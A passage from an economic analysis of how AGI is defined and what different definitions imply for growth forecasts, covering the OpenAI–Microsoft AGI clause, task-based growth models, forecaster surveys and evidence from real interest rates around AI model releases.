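| Minimal AGI | Legg | 65% before 2028 (provisional) | November 2026 |
| All human cognitive abilities | Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | Probably in 2027 | November 2026 |
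| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

### From ability to use

None of these definitions requires many people to use the AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates ability from use. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI until AI does half of them. The post gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and a 50% chance that the gap lasts less than ten years.

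If AGI arrived in 2034 and AI took the full ten years after that to reach half of all knowledge work, servers installed in 2034 would reach the end of a six-year accounting life in 2040, four years too soon. They could still earn plenty before then, since AI can fill a data centre with a smaller share of the work. But an investor who expected the revenue from half of all knowledge work to arrive with AGI would be ten years too early.

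Cost is one reason revenue can lag behind ability. AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports Legg as saying that AGI might exist soon but that deploying it was "decades away", partly because companies won't adopt something they can't afford. "Decades" may look too pessimistic now, but the distinction between AGI existing and being deployed still holds.

Some investors' bets could pay off without AGI. The fund manager Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AGI in 2027–28, according to Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*. He is pessimistic about Nvidia's long-term prospects because he thinks AI could learn to design chips more cheaply. He might be right about Nvidia years before AGI arrives if a system can do that but lacks other human abilities.

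### AGI as a contract term

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Its 2019 partnership with Microsoft covered "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI existed. This limit kept AGI out of a commercial licence, in line with OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone.

The charter's definition was too vague for that purpose. The Information, quoted by Willison, reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

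The test made sense as protection for investors, since they would lose their rights only once OpenAI was able to earn them their full return, but it was a poor test of what the AI could do. If three companies had equally capable AI and competed hard on price, none might ever make $100 billion, while a company with a much weaker product and no rivals might do so easily. Profit also depends on accounting choices, such as how many years a company takes to write off its servers. The reported wording referred to the *ability* to generate the profit, so the two sides could also have argued over projections long before OpenAI earned the money.

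In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service, Azure, would keep the exclusive right to offer outside developers access to the models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone, but the panel would still have needed a test for AGI. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

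Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms that removed the issue. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. The share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

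A hypothetical example shows how much a definition of AGI can be worth. Suppose OpenAI's revenue is $60 billion a year from 2028 to 2030 and it owes Microsoft 20%, or $12 billion a year. If the payments stop at AGI and a panel verifies AGI on the first day of 2028, OpenAI saves $36 billion. Each ten-point rise in the probability of that decision lowers Microsoft's expected payments by $3.6 billion. OpenAI would therefore want a looser definition and Microsoft a stricter one, although Microsoft would recover some of its loss through its shares in OpenAI.

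With fixed dates and a cap, the verdict on AGI has no effect on the payments. The tradeoff is that Microsoft will still have a licence to OpenAI's models if AGI arrives in 2029, which the original clause was meant to prevent. For a lender or a data centre landlord, though, a calendar date is usually a better contract term than the arrival of AGI.

### Huang's announcement

On 6 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He was congratulating OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, a new model trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. ASCII.jp reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments.

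Huang's post didn't define AGI. In March, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Even on that definition, his claim that AGI had arrived was untested. The analyst Gil Luria thought Astra could build such a company in theory, but called it "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, had done so.

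The definition is also a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy. A "$1 billion company" normally means one that investors value at $1 billion, which may have hardly any sales. Facebook agreed to pay that much for Instagram in 2012, when it had 13 employees and no revenue. Even if the AI's company added $1 billion to output every year, that would be about 0.003% of US GDP, too little to notice in the growth figures. About 300 such companies would raise GDP by 1%, and the gain would be smaller if they took business from existing firms.

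So AI could meet Huang's definition without raising TFP growth at all, let alone to the threshold of three times its historical average. Huang also sells the chips, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether that gave Huang a reason to declare AGI. The motive is a good reason to ask for the test behind the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. Legg called the claims by Nvidia and OpenAI executives premature.

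Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a stricter definition based on ten things a well-educated adult can do, such as mastering a new video game within hours. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not achieved AGI by that standard. He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is an older model than Astra, so his experience doesn't refute Huang, but it shows that a system can have an ability and still save its user no time.

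An executive order of 29 September directed US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The legal definition of AI didn't change. A government document that mentions buying "Super Intelligence" may therefore refer to ordinary software, and is no evidence that AI has reached Legg's third level.

### How to read a claim

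Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, starts with the question "Time until what?" People who discuss AI timelines may mean the arrival of a system with some ability, an effect on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Once the event is clear, these questions bring out most of what a definition leaves open:

1. Who decides whether it has happened, and do they gain or lose by the answer?
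2. What test do they use, and could the system fail it?
3. What does the work cost, including supervision, and how often does the system get it right?
4. Does physical work count?
5. Does anyone have to use the system, or is it enough that they could?

The third question is easy to underestimate. A task that uses $5 of computing and three hours of attention from someone paid $50 an hour costs $155. Errors also build up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish a hundred-step task without an error only 37% of the time.

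Here are the answers for OpenAI's AGI and the AI Futures Project's SAR.

| Question | OpenAI's AGI | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | OpenAI can announce it. The Microsoft contract no longer provides for a panel to check. | Nobody in particular. The evidence is mostly inside AI companies. |
| What test? | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, with no list of tasks | Whether a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human ones without AI |
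| Cost and reliability? | No stated cost. "Outperform" suggests at least human reliability. | No stated figures, but both would affect the company's choice. |
| Physical work? | Not excluded, and much paid work is physical | Only if AI research needs it |
| Use required? | No | No. The company only has to prefer the swap. |

An AI system could meet one definition without meeting the other. A system that was superb at AI research might be no help to a nurse or a plumber, and one that outperformed people at most paid work might still be worse than the world's best AI researchers at choosing experiments. The SAR test is more precise, but outsiders would struggle to apply it because only the company knows what it would choose. Neither definition includes how much customers would pay, which matters when valuing a data centre.

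### Questions that somebody can resolve

Forecasting platforms can't leave so much open, because they have to score people's forecasts. A typical question states the event, the evidence that will count and who settles disputes. On Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, a long-running question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A single system has to do all of the following:

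- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who can send text, images and audio try to tell it from a person.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, given suitable robotic hardware and ordinary written instructions.
- Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and at least 90% on average.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt.

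The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria, or when a majority of a three-person committee agrees that it does. Huang's post would not be enough, since it didn't mention model cars or any of the other tests.

Precise criteria can also be flawed. Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a system that knew virology well could still fall short of 75%. The criteria also include no limit on time or cost, so a system that took a month and $1 million to build the Ferrari would pass. A system that did half the world's office work would fail if it couldn't control a robot.

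An investor could instead write two questions. The first would be about ability: "By 31 December 2030, will a named independent evaluator report that one AI system completed at least 95% of 500 unpublished remote-work tasks, without help, to the standard clients accept from professionals and for no more than professionals charge?" Keeping the tasks unpublished makes it harder for developers to train on them. The second would be about revenue: "Will five named companies together report more than $1 trillion of AI revenue from outside customers in any calendar year up to 2030?"

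The revenue question needs rules too, since companies might label ordinary cloud services as AI or count money that they pay to one another. But it would be more useful to report ability and revenue separately than to combine them in one definition. If AI met the ability test but not the revenue test, the owner of a data centre could still be waiting for customers.

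## Turning a definition into a growth forecast

A forecaster might define transformative AI by an ability, such as doing most office work for no more than people charge. To turn that definition into a growth rate, the forecaster has to decide how much of the economy's work the AI could do, how much of that work is worth automating, how much automating it would save, how fast employers would adopt the AI, how much they would invest in response, and whether the AI would also speed up research.

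Economists often organise these assumptions in a *task-based model*, which treats production as a long list of tasks that people or machines can do. "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, uses a model of this kind and gives one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on growth.

### Acemoglu's low case

Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on those tasks, and the result is the rise in TFP. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs. AI could affect about 20% of US tasks, and employers will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs on those tasks fall by 27% on average. Labour is only a little over half of the total cost, so the total falls by about 14.4%. Then:

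rise in TFP = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

That is less than 0.07% a year. (The April 2024 draft that Cunningham quotes has a slightly higher total of 0.71%, which implies a cost saving of about 15.4%.) Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while many of the others depend heavily on context. Allowing for that brings the total below 0.53%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives roughly 0.05% a year from the published article, in line with the lower total, and a rise in GDP of 1.1–1.6% over the decade.

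When TFP rises, firms install more capital, so GDP rises by more than TFP did. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get the long-run gain in output per worker. The steady-state formula gives the same multiplier when capital earns a third of income. The response is larger in other models, such as one from the Bank for International Settlements, which assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, or 16% in total. GDP in that model ends up almost 30% higher, because investment rises and each industry gets cheaper supplies from the others.

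The speed of adoption determines when the gain arrives, and the gain stops growing once employers have automated everything worth automating. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast, AI's contribution to productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades. GDP is 1.5% higher by 2035 but only 3.7% higher by 2075.

A lasting rise in growth needs another source, and the usual candidate is research. In Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's scenario, the extra percentage point of annual growth comes from cognitive workers innovating faster with AI's help. Acemoglu mostly leaves this out. The critique *contra acemoglu on ai* calls omitting such channels the biggest problem with his paper, and argues that even a modest change, such as more computing-intensive research, could double productivity growth.

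### Which of his inputs have aged

The 20% comes from a 2023 study of what language models of GPT-4's generation could help with. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) criticises low forecasts in general for considering existing models and not future ones. The 23% comes from a study of whether computer vision systems would pay for themselves at the costs of the time, and AI work has become much cheaper since.

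The 27% is an average from experiments in which people worked with an AI assistant. It is a poor estimate for tasks that AI completes alone, where the saving on labour could approach 100%, minus the cost of checking the AI's work.

Leaving out research looks even worse. By September 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it and was on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Acemoglu's doubts about tasks that depend on context have held up better, and more capable AI doesn't by itself make a hospital or a ministry buy software faster.

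Suppose AI could affect half of all tasks, it is profitable to automate half of those, and automation cuts the total cost of each automated task by 40%. AI would then raise TFP by 10% over the decade, fifteen times Acemoglu's figure, but this would only increase TFP growth from 1% a year to about 2%. To average 3% a year, the bottom of the "3 to 5 times" threshold, TFP would have to end the decade about 22% higher than it otherwise would, for example through a 50% cost saving on 44% of all tasks. That is a lot, but it isn't outlandish for somebody who expects AGI by 2030.

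The growth forecast depends heavily on the inputs. Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, about ten times his estimate.

The formula is an approximation for small changes. If AI makes a large part of the economy's work almost free, the gain depends on how far that work can make up for a shortage of everything else.

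### Bottlenecks

Imagine that developing a drug takes two equally important tasks, designing molecules and testing them on patients. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. At zero, they are like left and right shoes, and extra designs are useless without extra tests. With an elasticity of 0.5, better designs can save some testing, but not much:

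output = 2 ÷ (1/design + 1/testing)

One unit each of design work and trials gives an output of 1. If AI doubles the amount of design work, output rises to 1.33. Ten times as much design work gives 1.82. Even an unlimited amount would only double output to 2, because design is half of the process and the trials haven't changed.

That assumes the designers stop working. If they can all run trials instead, testing doubles too and output reaches 4. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses a model with many tasks, in which displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The table applies the same elasticity of 0.5, with unlimited machines for the automated tasks and a starting output of 1.

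| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Defining AGI as covering "all" tasks rather than "most" can therefore imply a very different economy, even if the systems look similar in a demonstration. The forecast also depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.25, automating half of the tasks raises output by only 26% if workers don't move to the remaining tasks.

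Ordinary growth fits this model too. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plenty of capital, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes output per worker grow by about 2% a year, roughly the rate in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. Tripling that growth would require firms to automate about 3% of the remaining tasks a year, or a quarter of them in a decade. But Trammell and Korinek warn that new and often more complex tasks keep appearing, so extrapolating from today's list can make full automation seem closer than it is.

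### Automating all production

Trammell and Korinek have their own definition of transformative AI. AI meets it when it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth by itself. Today, giving the same workers more and more machines brings diminishing gains. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, the limit would disappear:

output = A × machines + B × workers

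Here *A* is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. Suppose *A* is 0.3, society invests half of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 10% a year (0.5 × 0.3 − 0.05) without any new technology, and output soon grows almost as fast. If *A* also rises, the growth rate keeps rising. Labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Natural resources could limit growth, since machines can't make more land or copper. Trammell and Korinek counter that these resources earn less than 5% of income and that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the ground. If the resource share stayed at 5%, full automation would raise capital's share from about a third to 95%. With TFP growth of 1% a year, the steady-state formula then gives output growth of 20% a year, up from 1.5%. The resource share could rise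 if resources became the new bottleneck, but on this account growth would accelerate for a long time first.

This case also reverses the usual order of the thresholds. An economy growing at 20% a year would reach the bottom of Cotra's range. But once automation was complete, its TFP would grow by only 1% a year, far below the TFP threshold, because the rest of the growth would come from adding machines.

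### Automating research

Research has a different bottleneck, because ideas get harder to find. In the models that Trammell and Korinek favour, the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, divided by the level of technology raised to the power β. The ratio λ/β determines how much extra research effort eventually raises the level of technology. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate this ratio at about one third for the whole economy, so doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by 26% (2 to the power of one third is 1.26). Spread over twenty years, that gain adds about 1.2 percentage points a year to growth during that period and nothing afterwards.

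If machines do the research, doubling the level of technology lets the economy afford twice as many machine researchers. But at a ratio of one third, twice as many researchers can support a level of technology only 26% higher. Each round of this feedback is therefore weaker than the last, and growth doesn't explode. With a ratio above one, each round would be stronger.

The ratio could be higher for AI. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that average ability fell as more people became researchers, and that without this effect the economy-wide ratio would be about three fifths. A developer can copy its best AI researcher, so average ability would not fall as it added more. Estimates for particular industries are higher still, at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software, although Trammell and Korinek caution that these estimates leave out what each field gained from others.

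Even a loop that fades could start with a large jump. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. However, adding virtual researchers would not make a chemical reaction finish sooner, and some experiments have to happen one after another. AI may also need data that only real economic activity produces.

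Automating production as well adds another feedback loop, because better technology raises output, and output pays for machines that both produce and do research. Growth then explodes if λ/(1 − α) is greater than β, where α is capital's share. If the economy-wide λ/β ratio of one third still applies, capital's share has to exceed two thirds. That share is about one third today and would be about 95% under full automation of production. So automating research alone probably wouldn't cause explosive growth across the economy, but automating both probably would. Automated research could also make automated production arrive sooner.

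Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek generalise this condition in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, as Trammell and Korinek describe it, better hardware and better software both increase the number of virtual researchers, so two feedback loops that would each fade alone can produce explosive growth together. If the ratio were 0.6 in each field, doubling the number of researchers would make both hardware and software about 1.5 times as good, which would support about 2.3 times the original number of researchers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* nevertheless describes the conditions for an explosion as demanding.

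### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, combines most of these steps in one simulation. Investment buys compute, which, along with better methods, lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more compute and research. According to Cunningham, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035 under the default settings.

Much of that result comes from how GATE sets investment. A single planner chooses how much to spend to maximise people's lifetime welfare. The planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, over a fifth of world output. Goldman Sachs estimates that actual AI investment in 2026 will be $1 trillion. Real investors don't know that automation will succeed, and they can't count on capturing the gains if it does.

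The model's growth figures also depend on its settings. Cunningham quotes growth of more than 20% with only 30% of tasks automated, but also growth of 12% with 40% automated. The two results can't both hold under the same assumptions, so a forecaster who cites either should give the settings behind it. Ege Erdil, the lead author, doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, and the model is meant to provide qualitative insight. It is most useful for showing how strong the feedback can be when nothing interrupts investment.

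### What forecasters expect

Few forecasters expect anything like GATE's 30%. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 "superforecasters" with proven records, and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030:

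- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
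- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract, and can control robots that help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. The scenarios didn't include adoption, and respondents were reminded that regulation or practical difficulties could delay it.

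On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. These estimates for the rapid scenario may already be too low. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, although its economic forecasts were hardly different. The AI Futures Project's much shorter timelines came nine months later.

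The table shows each group's median forecast. It combines the two professional AI groups, as Karger and colleagues do in most of their results. All figures are annual averages for the United States over five years.

| Group | GDP growth, 2025–29 | The same, if progress is rapid | GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid | TFP growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
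| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Even 2.5% is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are closer to 2% for the next few years. Karger and colleagues note in their summary that the United States has not had a decade of growth above 3.5% since 1992–2001.

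Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why such capable AI would add so little to growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power, chips and data centres. Some thought rapid progress might reduce growth by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working.

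The GDP growth of "about 4%" that experts expect under rapid progress doesn't meet the TFP threshold. Recent TFP growth is about 1% a year, so the medians of 2.2–2.5% in the last column are at most two and a half times as high. Under the steady-state formula, with a constant workforce and a capital share of 0.35, GDP growth of 4% corresponds to TFP growth of 2.6%, which is also too low. The AI professionals' forecast of 5.3% falls short too, because they expect labour's share of income to fall to 40%. With capital earning the other 60%, growth of 5.3% needs TFP growth of only 2.1%. At a capital share of 0.35, it would need 3.4%, which would meet the threshold.

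A longer baseline would make the threshold harder to reach. US TFP grew by around 2% a year in the postwar period, and three times that is 6%.

The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. The economists' pooled forecasts for 2025–29 give a one-in-four chance of growth above 4.7% under rapid progress, which is about what TFP growth of 3% would produce in the long run. They gave rapid progress a 14% probability, so their forecasts imply about a 3.5% chance of both, which is small but not negligible for someone financing a $32 billion data centre.

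### Why the forecasts differ so much

Cunningham compares 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. Half of them appear below, including a 2023 estimate from Goldman Sachs and a model of full automation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

| Forecast | What AI does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years | +0.07 points of TFP growth a year |
| Penn Wharton | Affects 10% of GDP, later perhaps 15% | +0.15 points of GDP growth a year to 2035 |
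| Aghion and Bunel | As in Acemoglu's formula, with higher inputs | +0.68 points of TFP growth a year |
| Goldman Sachs | Replaces up to a quarter of current work | +1.5 points of labour productivity growth a year |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation | About +2.7 points of productivity growth a year for ten years |
| Korinek and Suh | Automates all tasks within 20 years | Output growth of about 18% a year |
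| GATE | Automates most tasks within 20 years | World output growth of 30% a year by 2035 |

Some of the gap comes from measurement. Cunningham lists all of these figures in one column of "excess" growth, but the top row is TFP growth and the last two are total output growth, including the 2% or 3% that would have happened anyway. Adjusting for this barely narrows the gap. Acemoglu's 0.07 points become about 0.1 points of output per worker, and Korinek and Suh's 18% becomes about 16 points of extra growth, which is still about 160 times as much.

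A much bigger difference is the kind of AI each forecast assumes. Cunningham concludes that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI's abilities will improve, and much less about the economics. O'Neill and colleagues agree that the results differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. On this view, "AI will add 0.07 points" and "AI will bring 18% growth" are forecasts about different technologies.

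Karger and colleagues tested this by asking everyone about the same levels of AI ability, and reached the opposite conclusion. Disagreement about growth at a given level of ability accounted for 16.1% of the variation in economists' GDP forecasts for 2025–29, while disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile. Cunningham's range runs from a few per cent of tasks to all of them. The survey's calculation distinguished only between rapid progress and everything slower, so two people could both choose "rapid" while imagining very different machines. Karger and colleagues concede this, but they think the effect was small because respondents' written explanations described fairly similar systems. They also acknowledge that the sample may have missed people with the most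 extreme views on AI progress, and that prominently displaying historical growth rates may have pulled answers towards those rates. Cunningham's explanation therefore fits the huge gap between published models better, while the survey's fits the smaller gap between economists considering roughly the same AI.

Cunningham's view also implies that a forecaster who expects AGI soon will struggle to justify modest growth. If machines could do all work as cheaply as people, the standard models would give very fast growth, as Trammell and Korinek show. The survey's rapid scenario comes close to that condition, yet the economists expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of US working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. More than a third of working hours would still involve no generative AI twenty years after AI surpassed people at most tasks without costing more. Slow adoption explains the 2030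 figure well but the 2050 figure less well, because by then most firms would have had time to adopt AI or lose business to competitors that did.

However, the bottleneck table shows how much it can matter if AI does most tasks rather than all of them. Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work, and an AGI without enough robots would leave construction, nursing and much of manufacturing short of labour. Governments could restrict its use, and customers might insist on a human priest or childminder. *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers nine such objections and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but also concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. Karger and colleagues report its authors' odds of explosive growth as roughly 50% by 2100, and only if AI can broadly replace human labour.

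Cunningham's point is strong when AGI means machines that can do every job and the forecast covers decades, but weak for the first few years or for an AGI confined to a computer. Someone who predicts AGI in 2028 and 3.5% growth in 2050 may be right, but should be able to name the work that machines still can't or aren't allowed to do after 22 years, and explain why it is important enough to hold back the rest of the economy.

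## Inferring expectations from interest rates

Interest rates depend on what people do with their money, not on what experts say in surveys, so they might show how seriously investors take the possibility of very fast growth. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected transformative AI would drive up long-term real interest rates, which are the rates lenders earn after inflation.

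Their definition of transformative AI covers two outcomes. Aligned AI, which shares human values, could rapidly accelerate economic growth, while unaligned AI could cause human extinction. They treat the two together because expecting either one makes people less willing to save. People who expect to be far richer in 2050 have little reason to save for it, as do people who doubt that anyone will be alive then. If fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, interest rates rise.

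Chow and colleagues first made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, when long-term real rates were low. They offered two explanations. Either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

### The formula

Economists call the relationship behind this argument the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to unequal consumption × expected growth)

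*Impatience* is how much less people value something just because it comes a year later. At 1%, a person whose income never changed would want $101 next year in exchange for $100 today.

*Aversion to unequal consumption* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if the coefficient is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if the coefficient is 2. The higher the coefficient, the more reluctant people are to save money for a time when they will be richer.

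*Expected growth* is growth in consumption per person. GDP could grow faster than this for years if most of the extra output went into building data centres.

With impatience of 1% and a coefficient of 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. With a coefficient of 2, the rates are 5% and 61%. A yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 5% risk would raise the 3% rate to about 8%.

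Only long-term bonds reveal much about distant events. If everyone knew that growth would be 2% for ten years and 30% for the following twenty, a ten-year bond would still pay 3% a year, while a thirty-year bond would have to pay about 21%.

### A small chance of explosive growth

Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will be 30% a year for the next thirty years and a 90% chance that it will be 2%. They buy a bond before they know which growth rate will occur, so they have to average what the bond would be worth in each case, rather than average the two interest rates, which would give 5.8%.

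A bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years is worth $41.20 today at an interest rate of 3%. At 31% it is worth 3 cents, because its owner would by then be about 2,600 times richer and $100 would matter very little to them. The weighted average of these two values is $37.08, which corresponds to an interest rate of only 3.4%.

| Chance of 30% growth | Simple average of the two rates | Rate on a one-year bond | Rate on a thirty-year bond |
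| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 17.0% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 28.2% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth can lower the bond's price by at most 10%, however fast the growth is. Over thirty years, that adds only about a third of a percentage point to the bond's annual yield. A 10% chance of extinction during those thirty years has almost the same effect, because the bond is worth nothing if there is nobody to collect the $100.

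Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't close to certain of transformative AI, but poor evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance. A rise from 3.0% to 3.4% could easily have some other cause. Yet a 10% chance is enough to affect the plans of someone building a data centre.

### Evidence from countries and model releases

The formula is only useful if real interest rates follow expected growth. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that Chow and colleagues compared countries and found that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, and where growth turns out to be faster. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship.

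This supports the direction of the effect, at least for the usual differences in growth between countries. It can't confirm that 30% growth would bring 31% interest rates, and it has no bearing on extinction.

Andrews and Farboodi tested investors' reactions to AI more directly. The July 2026 version of their paper examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They looked at ordinary Treasury bonds and at TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so that their yields are real interest rates. (A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to the end.)

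Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted at least six weeks. It usually began two or three weeks before a model's release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some of the models. Andrews and Farboodi also found declines in the 2025 version of their paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024.

To see whether this was luck, they picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, they found that changes as extreme as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of the release, and 13% in a window of 30. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%. These results suggest that the changes were not luck, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

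The result is stronger when the releases are split by how forecasts of AI progress moved around them. Andrews and Farboodi used the Metaculus question about the first general AI system, the one that requires the system to assemble a model Ferrari. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where it moved earlier, with chance probabilities of 0.7% and 4%. No single release accounts for the pattern, though dropping some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

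The fall in real rates around AI releases appears to contradict Chow and colleagues' argument, which implies that good news about AI should raise them. Using a simple model with a coefficient of 2 on consumption growth, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy without scarcity) by 0.098 percentage points.

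Both readings are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the first would lower expected growth by almost 1.5 percentage points, most of the 2% in the example above. The second would require investors to have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%. It also can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary Treasuries and TIPS would both be worthless after such an outcome, so a change in its probability should affect their prices in the same proportion, but the price of long-term Treasuries rose relative to TIPS.

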